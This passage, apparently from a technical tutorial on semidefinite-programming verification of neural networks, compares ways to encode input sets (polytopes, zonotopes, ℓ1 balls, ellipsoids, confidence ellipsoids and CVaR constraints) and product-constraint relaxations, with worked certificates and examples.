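The six remaining products also admit six isolated points outside the hexagon. These are the tips of the six-pointed star formed by extending the hexagon's sides, and they lie at distance 2 from the centre, twice as far as the sides. At each tip, the slack is −1 for the side between it and the centre, 0 for the two neighbouring sides, and 2, 3 and 2 for the others. Each product of adjacent slacks is then either 0 or 6, so every tip satisfies all six constraints.

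The effect on the certificate is worse than six stray points. The basic ReLU conditions contain no terms quadratic in the pre-activations, since the corresponding block is zero in the matrix form that Kishida gives for a ReLU layer. The half-space claim contains no terms quadratic in x either. The part of the LMI that is quadratic in x is therefore HᵀΓH alone, which must be negative semidefinite, so its trace cannot be positive. The trace equals the sum of Γᵢⱼ HᵢHⱼᵀ over all i and j, and HᵢHⱼᵀ is ½ for every pair of adjacent sides. All six remaining multipliers must therefore be zero, which leaves the solver with no description of the input set. It can then prove only bounds that hold for every input in the plane.

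The dropped pairs are the ones with negative HᵢHⱼᵀ. The three products of opposite sides alone would be enough to describe the hexagon, since each confines x to the strip between two parallel lines, and the hexagon is the intersection of the three strips. A box is also an intersection of such strips, one for each pair of opposite faces. Opposite faces never meet, so the test would remove the n products that the usual box encoding relies on.

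The heuristic thus needs a safeguard. For a polytope that is symmetric about its centre, keeping all pairs of opposite faces is enough to describe the set and supply curvature. For other polytopes, the user can check that the remaining pairs still allow a nonzero, negative semidefinite HᵀΓH. A triangle needs no such check because every pair of its sides meets at a vertex, so the test keeps all three products.

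### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the image of a unit cube under an affine map:

X = {x_c + Gα : 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 for i = 1, …, m}.

The columns of G are the generators, and the numbers αᵢ are their coefficients. For example, the generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with x_c = 0 produce a hexagon with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1).

A zonotope can be encoded as a polytope by listing its faces, but it may have very many. In n dimensions, each choice of n − 1 generators in general position spans two parallel faces, so a zonotope with 20 generators in 10 dimensions can have 2 · 167,960 = 335,920 faces. The generators' coefficients range over a box with only 20 coordinates, and both encodings below use that box.

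**Constraining P.** The first encoding keeps x as the input variable and asks which matrices P are valid on the zonotope. Since

[x; 1] = T[α; 1] with T = [G  x_c; 0  1],

the quadratic form [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] equals [α;1]ᵀTᵀPT[α;1], a quadratic function of the coefficients. It has to be non-negative on the unit cube, where the box products αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) ≥ 0 hold. Their sum with multipliers 2γᵢ has the matrix

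B(Γ) = [−2Γ  Γ1; 1ᵀΓ  0],

where Γ is now diagonal with the entries γᵢ ≥ 0, and the symbol 1 beside it stands for a vector of ones. By the S-procedure, P is valid on the zonotope if some such Γ satisfies

TᵀPT − B(Γ) ⪰ 0.

This condition is from Fazlyab and colleagues. They state it as though every valid P satisfied it, but their derivation shows only that every P satisfying it is valid, and some valid matrices fail it. For example, the inequality x₁x₂ ≥ 0 is valid on the unit square, where G is the identity and x_c = 0. The condition would require x₁x₂ − 2γ₁x₁(1 − x₁) − 2γ₂x₂(1 − x₂) to be non-negative for all x. This function is zero at the origin and has slopes −2γ₁ and −2γ₂ there, so both multipliers must be zero. That leaves x₁x₂, which is negative at (1, −1).

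In the verification problem, P becomes a full symmetric matrix of unknowns, tied to Γ by a second LMI alongside the main one.

**Feeding the coefficients to the network.** The second encoding treats α as the input. An added linear layer computes x = x_c + Gα and passes it to the network. This layer creates no new neurons, because it merges with the first layer of the network:

W⁰x + b⁰ = (W⁰G)α + (W⁰x_c + b⁰).

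The result is an ordinary network on an ordinary box, with one multiplier γᵢ for each generator and no matrix P to search for.

### Which zonotope encoding is tighter?

The second encoding certifies every bound that the first certifies. To see this, suppose the multipliers P, Γ and Q satisfy the DeepSDP condition for a bound d in the first encoding. This condition is an LMI, M ⪯ 0, in the variables [x; z; 1], where z collects the hidden neurons. Let R be the matrix that maps [α; z; 1] to [x; z; 1]. The congruence RᵀMR is also negative semidefinite, because vᵀRᵀMRv is the original quadratic form evaluated at Rv. Its activation and output terms are the corresponding terms for the network with input α, and its input term is TᵀPT, padded with zeros for the neurons.

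By the condition on P, the matrix TᵀPT − B(Γ) is positive semidefinite. Replacing TᵀPT with B(Γ) therefore cannot increase the left-hand side, so the inequality still holds. The result is the LMI of the second encoding, with the same Γ, Q and d.

If the generators span the input space, the converse also holds and the two bounds are equal. Given a certificate in the second encoding, let p(x) be the largest value of the box expression Σ 2γᵢαᵢ(1 − αᵢ) over all real coefficients α that produce x. The box expression is concave and quadratic, so p is also quadratic, and its matrix P satisfies the condition of the first encoding. The LMI of the second encoding holds for every α that produces x, including the maximizer, so the main LMI of the first encoding holds too.

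The hexagon shows both forms at work. Its largest value of x₁ + x₂ is 4. In the coefficients, x₁ + x₂ = α₁ + α₂ + 2α₃, and

4 − α₁ − α₂ − 2α₃ = α₁(1 − α₁) + α₂(1 − α₂) + 2α₃(1 − α₃) + (1 − α₁)² + (1 − α₂)² + 2(1 − α₃)².

For a given x, the three box products in this identity have their largest sum at α₃ = (x₁ + x₂)/4. Substituting that value gives

p(x) = ¼(x₁ + x₂)(4 − x₁ − x₂) − ½(x₁ − x₂)²,

and the same bound follows in the original variables:

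4 − (x₁ + x₂) = p(x) + ¼(4 − x₁ − x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

When the two encodings give the same bounds, the choice between them depends on problem size. For 10 inputs, 20 generators and 100 neurons, the first encoding has 66 unknowns in P and 20 in Γ, with one LMI of size 111 and another of size 21. The second has 20 input multipliers and a single LMI of size 121.

The difference is larger when there are few generators. Suppose a 784-pixel image can vary only in brightness (the same amount is added to every pixel) and contrast (the image is scaled). The possible images form a zonotope with two generators in 784-dimensional space. The first encoding needs a matrix P with 308,505 unknowns. The second replaces the 784 inputs with two and needs two input multipliers. Because two generators do not span the input space, only the one-way comparison is guaranteed here, and it favours the second encoding.

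Kishida says the extension to random inputs can handle polytopes and zonotopes, but the paper's reachability experiment uses a disc.

### The ℓ1 ball

Zonotopes are symmetric about a centre, and so are all their faces. This excludes the triangle, and it also excludes the ℓ1 ball in three or more dimensions, whose faces are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. (Constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations on the coefficients, can represent any bounded polytope.) The ℓ1 ball of radius ε around the origin contains the points with

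|x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ ε.

The ℓ₁ ball of radius ε limits the total absolute change over all coordinates, so it allows a large change in one coordinate or small changes in many. As a polytope, it has one inequality ±x₁ ± … ± xₙ ≤ ε for every pattern of signs. In 10 dimensions, that makes 1,024 inequalities and 523,776 pairs of inequalities.

The pruning test helps little here. Two faces that share the sign of some coordinate also share the vertex on that axis, so they meet on the ball and the test keeps their product. Only the 512 pairs of opposite faces fail the test. The user would solve 523,776 feasibility problems to remove 0.1% of the products, and the 512 removed products are again the ones that describe the set on their own.

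Auxiliary variables are a better way to shrink the problem. Introduce a number tᵢ for each coordinate, with

tᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0,  tᵢ + xᵢ ≥ 0,  ε − (t₁ + … + tₙ) ≥ 0.

A point x lies in the ℓ1 ball exactly when some t satisfies the 2n + 1 inequalities, and in that case tᵢ = |xᵢ| works. These inequalities define a bounded polytope with nonempty interior in the 2n variables (x, t), so the exactness argument applies to their products. The network's output does not depend on t, as though the first layer had zero weights for these extra inputs.

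| Dimension n | Faces of the ℓ1 ball | Pairs | Inequalities with auxiliary variables | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 | 496 | 11 | 55 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 21 | 210 |

From three dimensions on, the auxiliary variables save multipliers, and they do so without loosening the bound. For a sign pattern σ, the slack of the corresponding face is a sum of the new slacks:

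ε − Σσᵢxᵢ = (ε − Σtᵢ) + Σ(tᵢ − σᵢxᵢ).

The product of two faces is therefore a sum of products of the new slacks, all with coefficient 1. Some terms are squares, such as (ε − Σtᵢ)², and the rest are among the 210 pairs. As before, leaving out the squares only lowers the left-hand side of the LMI, so the 210 products can certify any bound that the 523,776 products can. The new slacks add ten rows and columns to the LMI.

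## How are ellipsoids encoded, and when is an ellipsoid the natural input set?

An ellipsoid needs no pairwise products, because its definition already bounds a quadratic function. It is the set of points with ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length and A is a symmetric invertible matrix. The centre is −A⁻¹b, and A determines the directions and lengths of the axes. Both sides of the inequality are non-negative, so squaring it leaves the set unchanged:

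1 − (Ax + b)ᵀ(Ax + b) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues attach one multiplier μ ≥ 0 to this inequality, which gives

P = μ [−AᵀA  −Aᵀb; −bᵀA  1 − bᵀb].

For a ball of radius ε around a data point x\*, A is the identity matrix divided by ε and b = −x\*/ε. Multiplying the inequality by ε² gives ε² − ‖x − x\*‖² ≥ 0.

With a box, the solver uses n multipliers to shape an ellipsoid around the set. Here the shape is fixed, and μ only sets the weight of the input constraint relative to the rest of the LMI. The best weight still depends on the claim. For cᵀx ≤ d on the unit ball,

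2(d − cᵀx) = μ(1 − ‖x‖²) + μ‖x − c/μ‖² + (2d − μ − ‖c‖²/μ),

so μ proves the claim if the last bracket is non-negative. The smallest such d is ½(μ + ‖c‖²/μ). Choosing μ = ‖c‖ brings it down to ‖c‖, the true maximum.

### Why one inequality is enough

Many other quadratic inequalities hold on the unit ball, such as 1 − x₁² ≥ 0. Adding them to the problem cannot improve the bound because of the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971. Pólik and Terlaky give three proofs of it in *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (2007). The lemma applies to quadratic functions q₀ and q₁ when q₁ is strictly positive at some point. If q₀ is non-negative wherever q₁ is, then some multiplier τ ≥ 0 makes q₀ − τq₁ non-negative everywhere. For an ellipsoid, q₁ = 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² equals 1 at the centre, so the positivity condition always holds.

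Every quadratic function that is non-negative on the ellipsoid is therefore a multiple of q₁ plus a quadratic function that is non-negative everywhere. For example,

1 − x₁² = (1 − ‖x‖²) + x₂² + … + xₙ².

As with the squares of a polytope's slacks, leaving out the additional squares keeps the LMI valid, so any certificate that uses 1 − x₁² ≥ 0 also works with the ball inequality in its place. Fazlyab and his co-authors write 𝒫_X as the multiples of the single matrix above. This leaves out valid matrices such as the one for 1 − x₁² ≥ 0, but the S-lemma shows that including them would not certify any more properties.

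As with the neuron on [−5, 1], the S-procedure can fail when a collection of points satisfies the constraints only on average. One of the proofs in the survey also shows why a single constraint avoids this failure. If there is just one constraint, we can mix a member that satisfies it with one that violates it until one of the mixtures satisfies it with equality. Repeating this step produces a collection with the same averages in which every member satisfies the constraint. (Some members may end up at infinity, and the proof uses the strictly feasible point to bring them back.) If q₀ is negative on average, it must then be negative at some member of this new collection, so the claim was false. With several constraints, this argument can fail because a mixture that satisfies one constraint may violate another.

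The strict feasibility condition fails when ε = 0, because the ball shrinks to a single point. In one dimension, with x\* = 0, the constraint is −x² ≥ 0. The claim x ≤ 0 is true, but no multiplier τ proves it, because −x + τx² is negative for small positive x. The multiplier 1/(4d) proves x ≤ d for every d > 0, but it grows without limit as d approaches zero. It is better to substitute the values of fixed inputs than to encode them as a ball of radius zero.

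The S-lemma applies only to statements about the input, so inequalities that link inputs to neurons can still help, as the line above the ReLU graph did.

The guarantee also stops applying when a second constraint cuts the ellipsoid. This is common with image perturbations, since a ball around an image may include pixel values outside the permitted range. On the half-disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 0, for example, the inequality x₁(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 holds, but no constant multipliers on the two original constraints prove it. The condition at the origin forces the multiplier on the disc constraint to be zero. The remaining expression, (1 − τ)x₁ − x₁x₂, where τ is the multiplier on x₁ ≥ 0, takes negative values for every τ. Pólik and Terlaky give an exact condition for a convex quadratic constraint combined with one linear inequality. Their condition replaces the constant multiplier on the linear inequality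 with a linear function of x, and they remark that the resulting problem is no easier than the original.

### Perturbations of limited length

An ℓ2 perturbation changes a data point by a vector of length at most ε. For an image, the squared changes to the pixels must sum to at most ε², so if all n pixels change equally, each can change by at most ε/√n. In an ℓ∞ ball, every pixel can change by ε at the same time.

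Over the ball, a first-layer neuron with weight vector w and bias b₀ has a pre-activation between wᵀx\* + b₀ − ε‖w‖ and wᵀx\* + b₀ + ε‖w‖, and each bound is attained at some point in the ball. Interval arithmetic encloses the ball in a box and replaces ‖w‖ with |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, which can be √n times as large. A verifier that uses these wider intervals may fail to prove that a neuron is always active, and then cannot use the equation y = x for that neuron. The same factor of √n appears in *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a faster method that brings SDP-based bounds into bound propagation.

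### Random inputs

Sensor noise is often random and unbounded. No bounded set contains every possible value of a Gaussian input, for example. The user can instead choose a set that contains the input with probability at least p and verify the network on it. If the network maps this whole set into the safe set, its output is safe with probability at least p. The true probability may be higher, since inputs outside the chosen set can also produce safe outputs.

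Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use ellipsoids for this purpose. Let x have mean x̄ and an invertible covariance matrix V. Their confidence ellipsoid is

(x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄) ≤ r²,

where r² depends on p and on what the user knows about the distribution. The rescaled input z = V^(−1/2)(x − x̄) has mean zero, and each of its coordinates has variance 1. The left-hand side equals ‖z‖², whose mean is therefore n.

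If x is Gaussian, ‖z‖² has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and r² is the p-quantile of that distribution. If the user knows only the mean and covariance, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(‖z‖² ≥ r²) ≤ n/r²,

so r² = n/(1 − p) is enough. This is the multivariate Chebyshev inequality, and the short derivation is that of Navarro (2013), in *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*.

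| Inputs n | r² for a Gaussian, p = 0.95 | r² from mean and covariance only, p = 0.95 | Ratio of the radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 83.7 | 1,280 | 3.9 |

For two inputs, the ellipse for an unknown distribution has 6.7 times the area of the ellipse for a Gaussian. Navarro instead fixes the ellipse and compares the probabilities. With n = 2 and r² = 8, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the input lies inside with probability at least 75%, while a Gaussian input lies inside with probability 98%.

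The Chebyshev radius is the smallest for which the guarantee holds for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. For example, r² = 39 is too small when n = 2 and p = 0.95. A distribution could put 5.06% of its probability evenly on the circle ‖z‖² = 39.5 and the rest at the mean. It would have the correct covariance, since 0.0506 · 39.5 ≈ 2, but the ellipse with r² = 39 would contain the input with a probability of only 94.94%.

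An older version of the inequality uses a ball around the mean, with squared radius trace(V)/(1 − p). *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors* (2007) compares the ball's volume with the ellipsoid's. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 100, the ball has about five times the area of the ellipse, because it allows the low-variance input to vary as much as the high-variance one.

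In practice the mean and covariance are usually estimated. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, derive a bound for an ellipsoid built from N independent samples. For two inputs and p = 0.95, r² must be about 51 with 100 samples and about 41 with 1,000, compared with 40 when the moments are known exactly. The probability in their theorem is taken over both the N samples and the new input, so an ellipsoid built from an unlucky set of samples can contain less than 95% of the probability.

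If some combination of inputs never varies, V has no inverse. Navarro's version for this case replaces n with the number of directions in which the inputs vary. The verifier can then treat the coordinates along those directions as the network's input and merge the linear map from these coordinates to the original inputs into the first layer, as with a zonotope.

### The confidence-ellipsoid experiment

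In their October 2019 experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues gave random networks a Gaussian input with mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2. The networks had two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. The ellipse that contains the input with 95% probability has semi-axes of 2.45 and 3.46. For each network, they solved an SDP, with one multiplier for this ellipse, to compute an ellipse that encloses the outputs. They plotted the computed ellipse against 10,000 sampled outputs and the image of the input ellipse.

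Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate the method with plots but report no coverage rates or area ratios, so it is hard to judge how much of the looseness comes from the SDP and how much from enclosing a non-convex image in an ellipse.

A confidence ellipsoid can also be needlessly loose for a single half-space claim. Suppose a network with 64 Gaussian inputs outputs cᵀx, which has standard deviation σ. With probability 95%, the output is at most 1.64σ above its mean. But the 95% ellipsoid restricts the input in all 64 directions, although the claim concerns only one, so it contains points where the output is √83.7 σ ≈ 9.1σ above the mean. No certificate based on the ellipsoid can prove a smaller bound.

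### Constraining the average of the worst cases

Kishida takes a different approach in which the input constraint need not hold at every point. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level δ is the average loss over the worst share δ of outcomes. Worst-case CVaR is the largest value this average can take over all distributions with a given mean and covariance. The input constraint becomes

worst-case CVaR of −[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≤ 0.

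A smaller δ makes the condition stricter. The quadratic inequality may fail for some inputs, but the failures must be small or rare enough that the quadratic's average over the worst fraction δ of inputs is at most zero.

The LMI does not change. For every x, it implies that the output quadratic is at most −[x;1]ᵀP[x;1]. CVaR preserves this order, so the worst-case CVaR of the output quadratic is also at most zero. The output then violates the claim with probability at most δ, and the CVaR bound also limits the size of the violations.

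A small SDP checks whether a matrix P meets the input condition. For inputs with mean zero, the constraint k − xᵀMx ≥ 0, with M positive semidefinite, passes this check whenever k ≥ trace(MV)/δ. If M = V⁻¹, then trace(MV) = n and the smallest allowed k is n/δ, which gives the Chebyshev ellipsoid for p = 1 − δ. Kishida proves that the two input sets coincide when the shape is fixed this way.

The method has an advantage when M can vary. With M = ccᵀ, the constraint describes the slab |cᵀx| ≤ σ/√δ, where σ is the standard deviation of cᵀx. At δ = 0.05, the slab extends to 4.5σ for any number of inputs, while the Chebyshev ellipsoid extends to 6.3σ for two inputs and 35.8σ for 64. For a box with half-widths σᵢ/√δ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of xᵢ, any weighted sum of the box inequalities with non-negative multipliers also satisfies the CVaR condition. Each certificate uses only one such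 sum, so the proof holds even if the box contains the input with probability less than 1 − δ.

Kishida allows any shape that affine or quadratic functions can describe, including ellipsoids, polytopes and hyperplanes, whereas the confidence-ellipsoid method allows only ellipsoids. The conditions on P are linear, so the solver could choose P together with the other multipliers. According to Kishida, however, the user typically fixes P once the input set is specified, which gives up the freedom to adapt M to the claim.

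The closed-loop experiment compares three input sets for a linear system with two state variables and a small network as its controller. The network has three hidden neurons and approximates a stabilising linear controller. Each state variable has variance ¼ and mean zero, and every input set is a disc:

| Method | Squared radius | Values in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 1 | 1 |
| Confidence ellipsoid, level p | 1/(2(1 − p)) | 0.56, 1 and 5 for p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 |
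| Worst-case CVaR, level δ | 1/(2δ) | 5, 1 and 0.56 for δ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 |

A uniform distribution on the unit disc has mean zero and covariance I/4, and all its samples have norm at most 1. From the mean and covariance alone, one can guarantee only that a sample lies in this disc with probability at least 50%. A 90% guarantee requires a disc with five times the area. The confidence and CVaR methods produced identical ellipses for the next state, as the proof implies. Some samples from a heavy-tailed t-distribution fell outside these ellipses, which a guarantee below 100% allows.

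A second experiment, on handwritten digits, used δ = 0.2 and simulated inputs with the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The classifier was correct on every sample from the uniform and normal distributions and on 94.3% of those from the t-distribution. For the t-distribution, the margin between the score for 6 and the highest other score averaged −0.09 over the worst 20% of samples. The certificate concerns products of score differences rather than this margin, so the negative average is consistent with it but shows that it does not guarantee a positive margin in the tail.

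### The price of swapping shapes

A user might replace a box with an ellipsoid to use fewer multipliers, or an ellipsoid with a box because a tool accepts only boxes. The smallest ellipsoid around the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ is the ball of radius √n, and the smallest box around the unit ball is that same cube. If vₙ is the volume of the unit ball, the first replacement multiplies the volume of the set by vₙn^(n/2)/2ⁿ and the second by 2ⁿ/vₙ.

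| Dimension n | Ball around a cube | Box around a ball | Largest loss in a linear bound, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 249 | 402 | 3.16 |

Replacing a cube with the ball around it, or a ball with the box around it, affects a single bound less than the volumes suggest. The maximum of a linear function of the input grows by a factor of at most √n. The ball around a cube is loosest along the coordinate axes, while the box around a ball is loosest towards its corners. For a 784-pixel image, replacing an ℓ2 ball of radius ε with a box allows changes of length up to 28ε.

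Replacing a cube with the ball around it, or a ball with the box around it, cannot tighten the bound if the activation constraints stay the same. In the first case, the ball's inequality is the sum of the cube's inequalities, so it was already available to the solver. In the second, each box inequality 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 is the unit ball's inequality plus the squares of the other coordinates. Sometimes the replacement doesn't loosen the bound either. For the network that returns the larger of its two inputs, the best certificate on the square already used the disc's inequality, so starting from the disc gives the same bound of √2.

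A box is a worse substitute for an ellipsoid when the inputs are correlated. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the smallest box around their confidence ellipse has 2.9 times its area, compared with 1.27 times if they were uncorrelated. The difference x₁ − x₂ can be 4.5 times as large in the box as in the ellipse, because the box allows one input to be at its maximum while the other is at its minimum.

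## Do extra inequalities for the same input set tighten the bound?

Extra inequalities can tighten the bound even when the original list already describes the input set exactly. The solver works with weighted sums of the listed inequalities plus squares, so the bound depends on whether these sums produce every quadratic function that is non-negative on the set. The S-lemma guarantees this for an ellipsoid, but it usually fails for a box.

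An n-dimensional box is defined by 2n linear inequalities, a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. If each is written as a non-negative expression, the product of any two is also non-negative on the box, which gives 2n² − n quadratic constraints. The usual encoding keeps only the n constraints that multiply the lower and upper bounds on the same coordinate. These already exclude every point outside the box, so adding the products of bounds on different coordinates doesn't change the input set, but it can still tighten the verification bound.

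### The product of two coordinates

The minimum of x₁x₂ over the unit square [0, 1]² is 0. With the usual products and a multiplier γ on each, the S-procedure looks for the largest t for which

x₁x₂ − t − γx₁(1 − x₁) − γx₂(1 − x₂)

is non-negative for all real x₁ and x₂. The terms of degree two, γx₁² + x₁x₂ + γx₂², rule out γ < ½. For γ ≥ ½, the expression is smallest at x₁ = x₂ = γ/(2γ + 1), which gives t = −γ²/(2γ + 1). The best choice is γ = ½, and the bound is −1/8:

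x₁x₂ + 1/8 = ½x₁(1 − x₁) + ½x₂(1 − x₂) + ½(x₁ + x₂ − ½)².

Unequal multipliers do not improve the bound. The points (0.683, −0.183) and (−0.183, 0.683), with exact coordinates (1 ± √3)/4, both lie outside the square, and x₁x₂ = −1/8 at each. The expressions x₁(1 − x₁) and x₂(1 − x₂) each average zero over the two points, so no weighting of them can exclude both points.

The product x₁x₂ ≥ 0 excludes it at once. With a multiplier of 1 on this inequality, the bound is 0, the true minimum.

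### Does this matter for a network's output?

In their discussion of problem size, Fazlyab and colleagues report that adding the remaining products of a box did not tighten the relaxation in their computations. They give no figures. This result comes from the networks they tried and does not hold for every network.

The network f(x) = x₂ + z with z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which returns the larger of its two inputs, is a counterexample. On [−1, 1]² the best bound from the two usual products was √2 ≈ 1.41. Adding (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 lowers it to 5/4:

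5/4 − f(x) = ¼(1 − x₁²) + ¼(1 − x₂²) + ½(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + ((x₁ − x₂)z − z²) + (z − ½(x₁ − x₂) − ½)².

The improvement is easy to miss in experiments on small boxes. On a box of half-width 0.1 around (1, 1), this network's true maximum is 1.1, and the extra product lowers the bound only from 1.141 to 1.125. Fazlyab and colleagues used half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2 in their synthetic examples. If few neurons switch on or off within such a box, the network is also close to linear there, and the usual products already give exact bounds for linear functions. Either effect may explain what they saw.

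### When are all the products enough?

For a two-dimensional box, the six pairwise products and squares generate every quadratic that is non-negative on the box. A matrix is *completely positive* if it is a sum of terms vvᵀ in which every vector v has only non-negative entries. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* notes that the converse holds for matrices with at most four rows, and the proof for the box uses this fact.

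A quadratic that is non-negative on the unit square also has a non-negative average over any collection of points that satisfies the square's six product inequalities on average. Each point has four slacks, x₁, 1 − x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₂, and the averages of their products form a 4 × 4 matrix. This matrix is positive semidefinite with non-negative entries. Every 4 × 4 matrix with these properties is completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of terms vvᵀ with non-negative vectors v. At every point in the collection, the first two slacks have the same sum as the last two, and the vectors v inherit this property. Each nonzero v can therefore be rescaled to hold the slacks of a point in the square. The collection thus has the same averages as a collection of points in the square, so the quadratic's average cannot be negative. Duality turns this result into a certificate that the quadratic is non-negative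 on the square.

The same argument covers triangles and tetrahedra, which have three and four slacks. A three-dimensional box has six, and there the products fall short. On [−1, 1]³ the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum lies at a vertex and equals −1. With all 15 products the best bound is −3/2:

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + 3/2 = ½(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²) + ½(1 − x₃²) + ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

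The six reorderings of √1.5 · (1, −1, 0) show that no better bound is possible. Over these points, each coordinate averages 0, its square averages 1, and the product of two different coordinates averages −½. All 15 products have non-negative averages, and the function averages −3/2.

Deciding whether a quadratic is non-negative on a box is NP-hard in general, because it includes maximum cut, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph's nodes into two groups. The whole cone of such quadratics is therefore unlikely to have a manageable description for large n. Even sets in the plane are still a research topic. *Quadratic Convexification of a Square Truncated by a Hyperbola* (2026) and *Nonnegative Quadratics over a Quadrant with a Bilinear Constraint* (Zhang, Ouyang and Yang, 2026) both deal with simple shapes cut by a curved constraint, and cite a 2010 paper by Anstreicher and Burer on low-dimensional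 quadratic forms.

### Multiplying input bounds by neuron inequalities

The result for two dimensions settles how far input inequalities can help the network that returns the larger input. Any further quadratic inequality on the square is a combination of the six products and squares, so 5/4 is the limit. More facts about the ReLU alone won't help either. Consider these four inputs:

| Input | Weight | Network output |
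|---|---|---|
| (3/2, 1/2) | 3/8 | 3/2 |
| (1/2, 3/2) | 3/8 | 3/2 |
| (1/2, −1/2) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| (−1/2, 1/2) | 1/8 | 1/2 |

All six products of the square have non-negative weighted averages over these inputs, and the output averages 5/4. The network actually computes these outputs, so every inequality that holds for a ReLU on all inputs also holds here.

We can also multiply a ReLU inequality by an input bound. On the square, z ≥ 0 and 1 − x₁ ≥ 0, so z(1 − x₁) ≥ 0. Similarly, the ReLU inequality z ≥ x₁ − x₂ and the bound x₂ ≤ 1 give (z − x₁ + x₂)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0. With these two constraints, the bound drops to (6 − √2)/4 ≈ 1.146. The certificate uses multipliers of (2 − √2)/4 for each of the usual box products, 1/√2 for each new product and 1 + 1/√2 for the ReLU equation, leaving a single square.

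| Inequalities on the inputs and the neuron | Best bound (true maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Usual box products and basic ReLU conditions | 1.414 |
| The same, plus (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) ≥ 0 | 1.25 |
| The same as the first row, plus the two input–neuron products | 1.146 |
| All pairwise products of the linear inequalities on x₁, x₂ and z | 1.146 |

The product of the two input bounds gets a multiplier of zero once the input–neuron products are included. In this example, it tightened the bound only by partly making up for the absence of those products.

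DeepSDP already contains some products of this type between neurons. For neuron i with pre-activation xᵢ and output yᵢ, let pᵢ = yᵢ and qᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. Both are non-negative, and the ReLU equation says that pᵢqᵢ = 0. The link that DeepSDP can add between neurons i and j then becomes

pᵢqⱼ + pⱼqᵢ ≥ 0.

*A Unified View* lists pᵢqⱼ ≥ 0 and pⱼqᵢ ≥ 0 as separate constraints in its version of DeepSDP, which is slightly stronger than requiring only that their sum be nonnegative. Fazlyab and colleagues found most of these links redundant, but left open how to tell in advance which to keep.

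### Putting all the difficulty into one condition

Products can represent the network exactly if their matrix is required to be completely positive. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* splits every value x in the network into two non-negative parts p and q, with x = p − q. For a neuron, p is the ReLU output, and the equation pq = 0 defines the activation. A non-negative slack variable turns each inequality on the input into an equation. The unknowns are the vector of all these quantities and the matrix of their products.

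Three requirements then replace the original problem:

- Each linear equation aᵀv = b holds for the vector v, and the matching entries of the product matrix satisfy the squared equation (aᵀv)² = b².
- The entry for pq is zero for every neuron.
- The full matrix, bordered by the vector and the constant 1, is completely positive.

Because the matrix is completely positive, it is a sum of outer products of non-negative vectors with themselves. The pair of conditions on each equation forces every vector to satisfy that equation, by the equality case of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The entry for pq is a sum of non-negative numbers, so if it is zero, pq is zero in every vector. Each vector is thus a scaled copy of a run of the network on an allowed input, and the optimal value equals the true optimum. The optimal matrix can still have rank above one, because it may mix several runs that attain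 the same value.

All the constraints are linear except complete positivity, which no known method can check efficiently. The natural relaxation instead requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries, both of which complete positivity implies. The vectors in the sum may then have negative entries, so pq can be positive in one vector and negative in another. A hierarchy of larger SDPs closes the relaxation gap in the limit.

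As with polytopes, the non-negative entries already imply all the pairwise products, so the user does not need to list them. However, the matrix is larger than in DeepSDP. For a network with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, it has 31 rows instead of 13.

On the same 100 random networks used to test the input constraints, the relaxation was usually the tightest of those compared and often exact. DeepSDP was sometimes exact, and the SDP of Raghunathan et al. never was. Both had median gaps orders of magnitude larger than the relaxation's. The relaxation needs the squared equations for the network's weights, since removing them produced relative errors between 63 and 40,000. These results may not hold for larger networks, because the ones tested were tiny.

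### Product constraints in larger networks

Optimisation researchers call this approach the reformulation–linearisation technique (RLT). It multiplies pairs of linear inequalities together, then replaces each product of variables with the corresponding entry of the SDP's matrix, so that the resulting inequalities are linear in the unknowns.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) introduced LayerSDP, the verifier that later RLT work extends. LayerSDP replaces the single large matrix with a smaller one for each pair of consecutive layers and requires the matrices to agree on the layer they share. This split leaves the bound unchanged. LayerSDP tightens the bound by adding a linear inequality that keeps each neuron's output on or below the straight line above the ReLU graph. It uses only the usual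 products of bounds, one per input or neuron.

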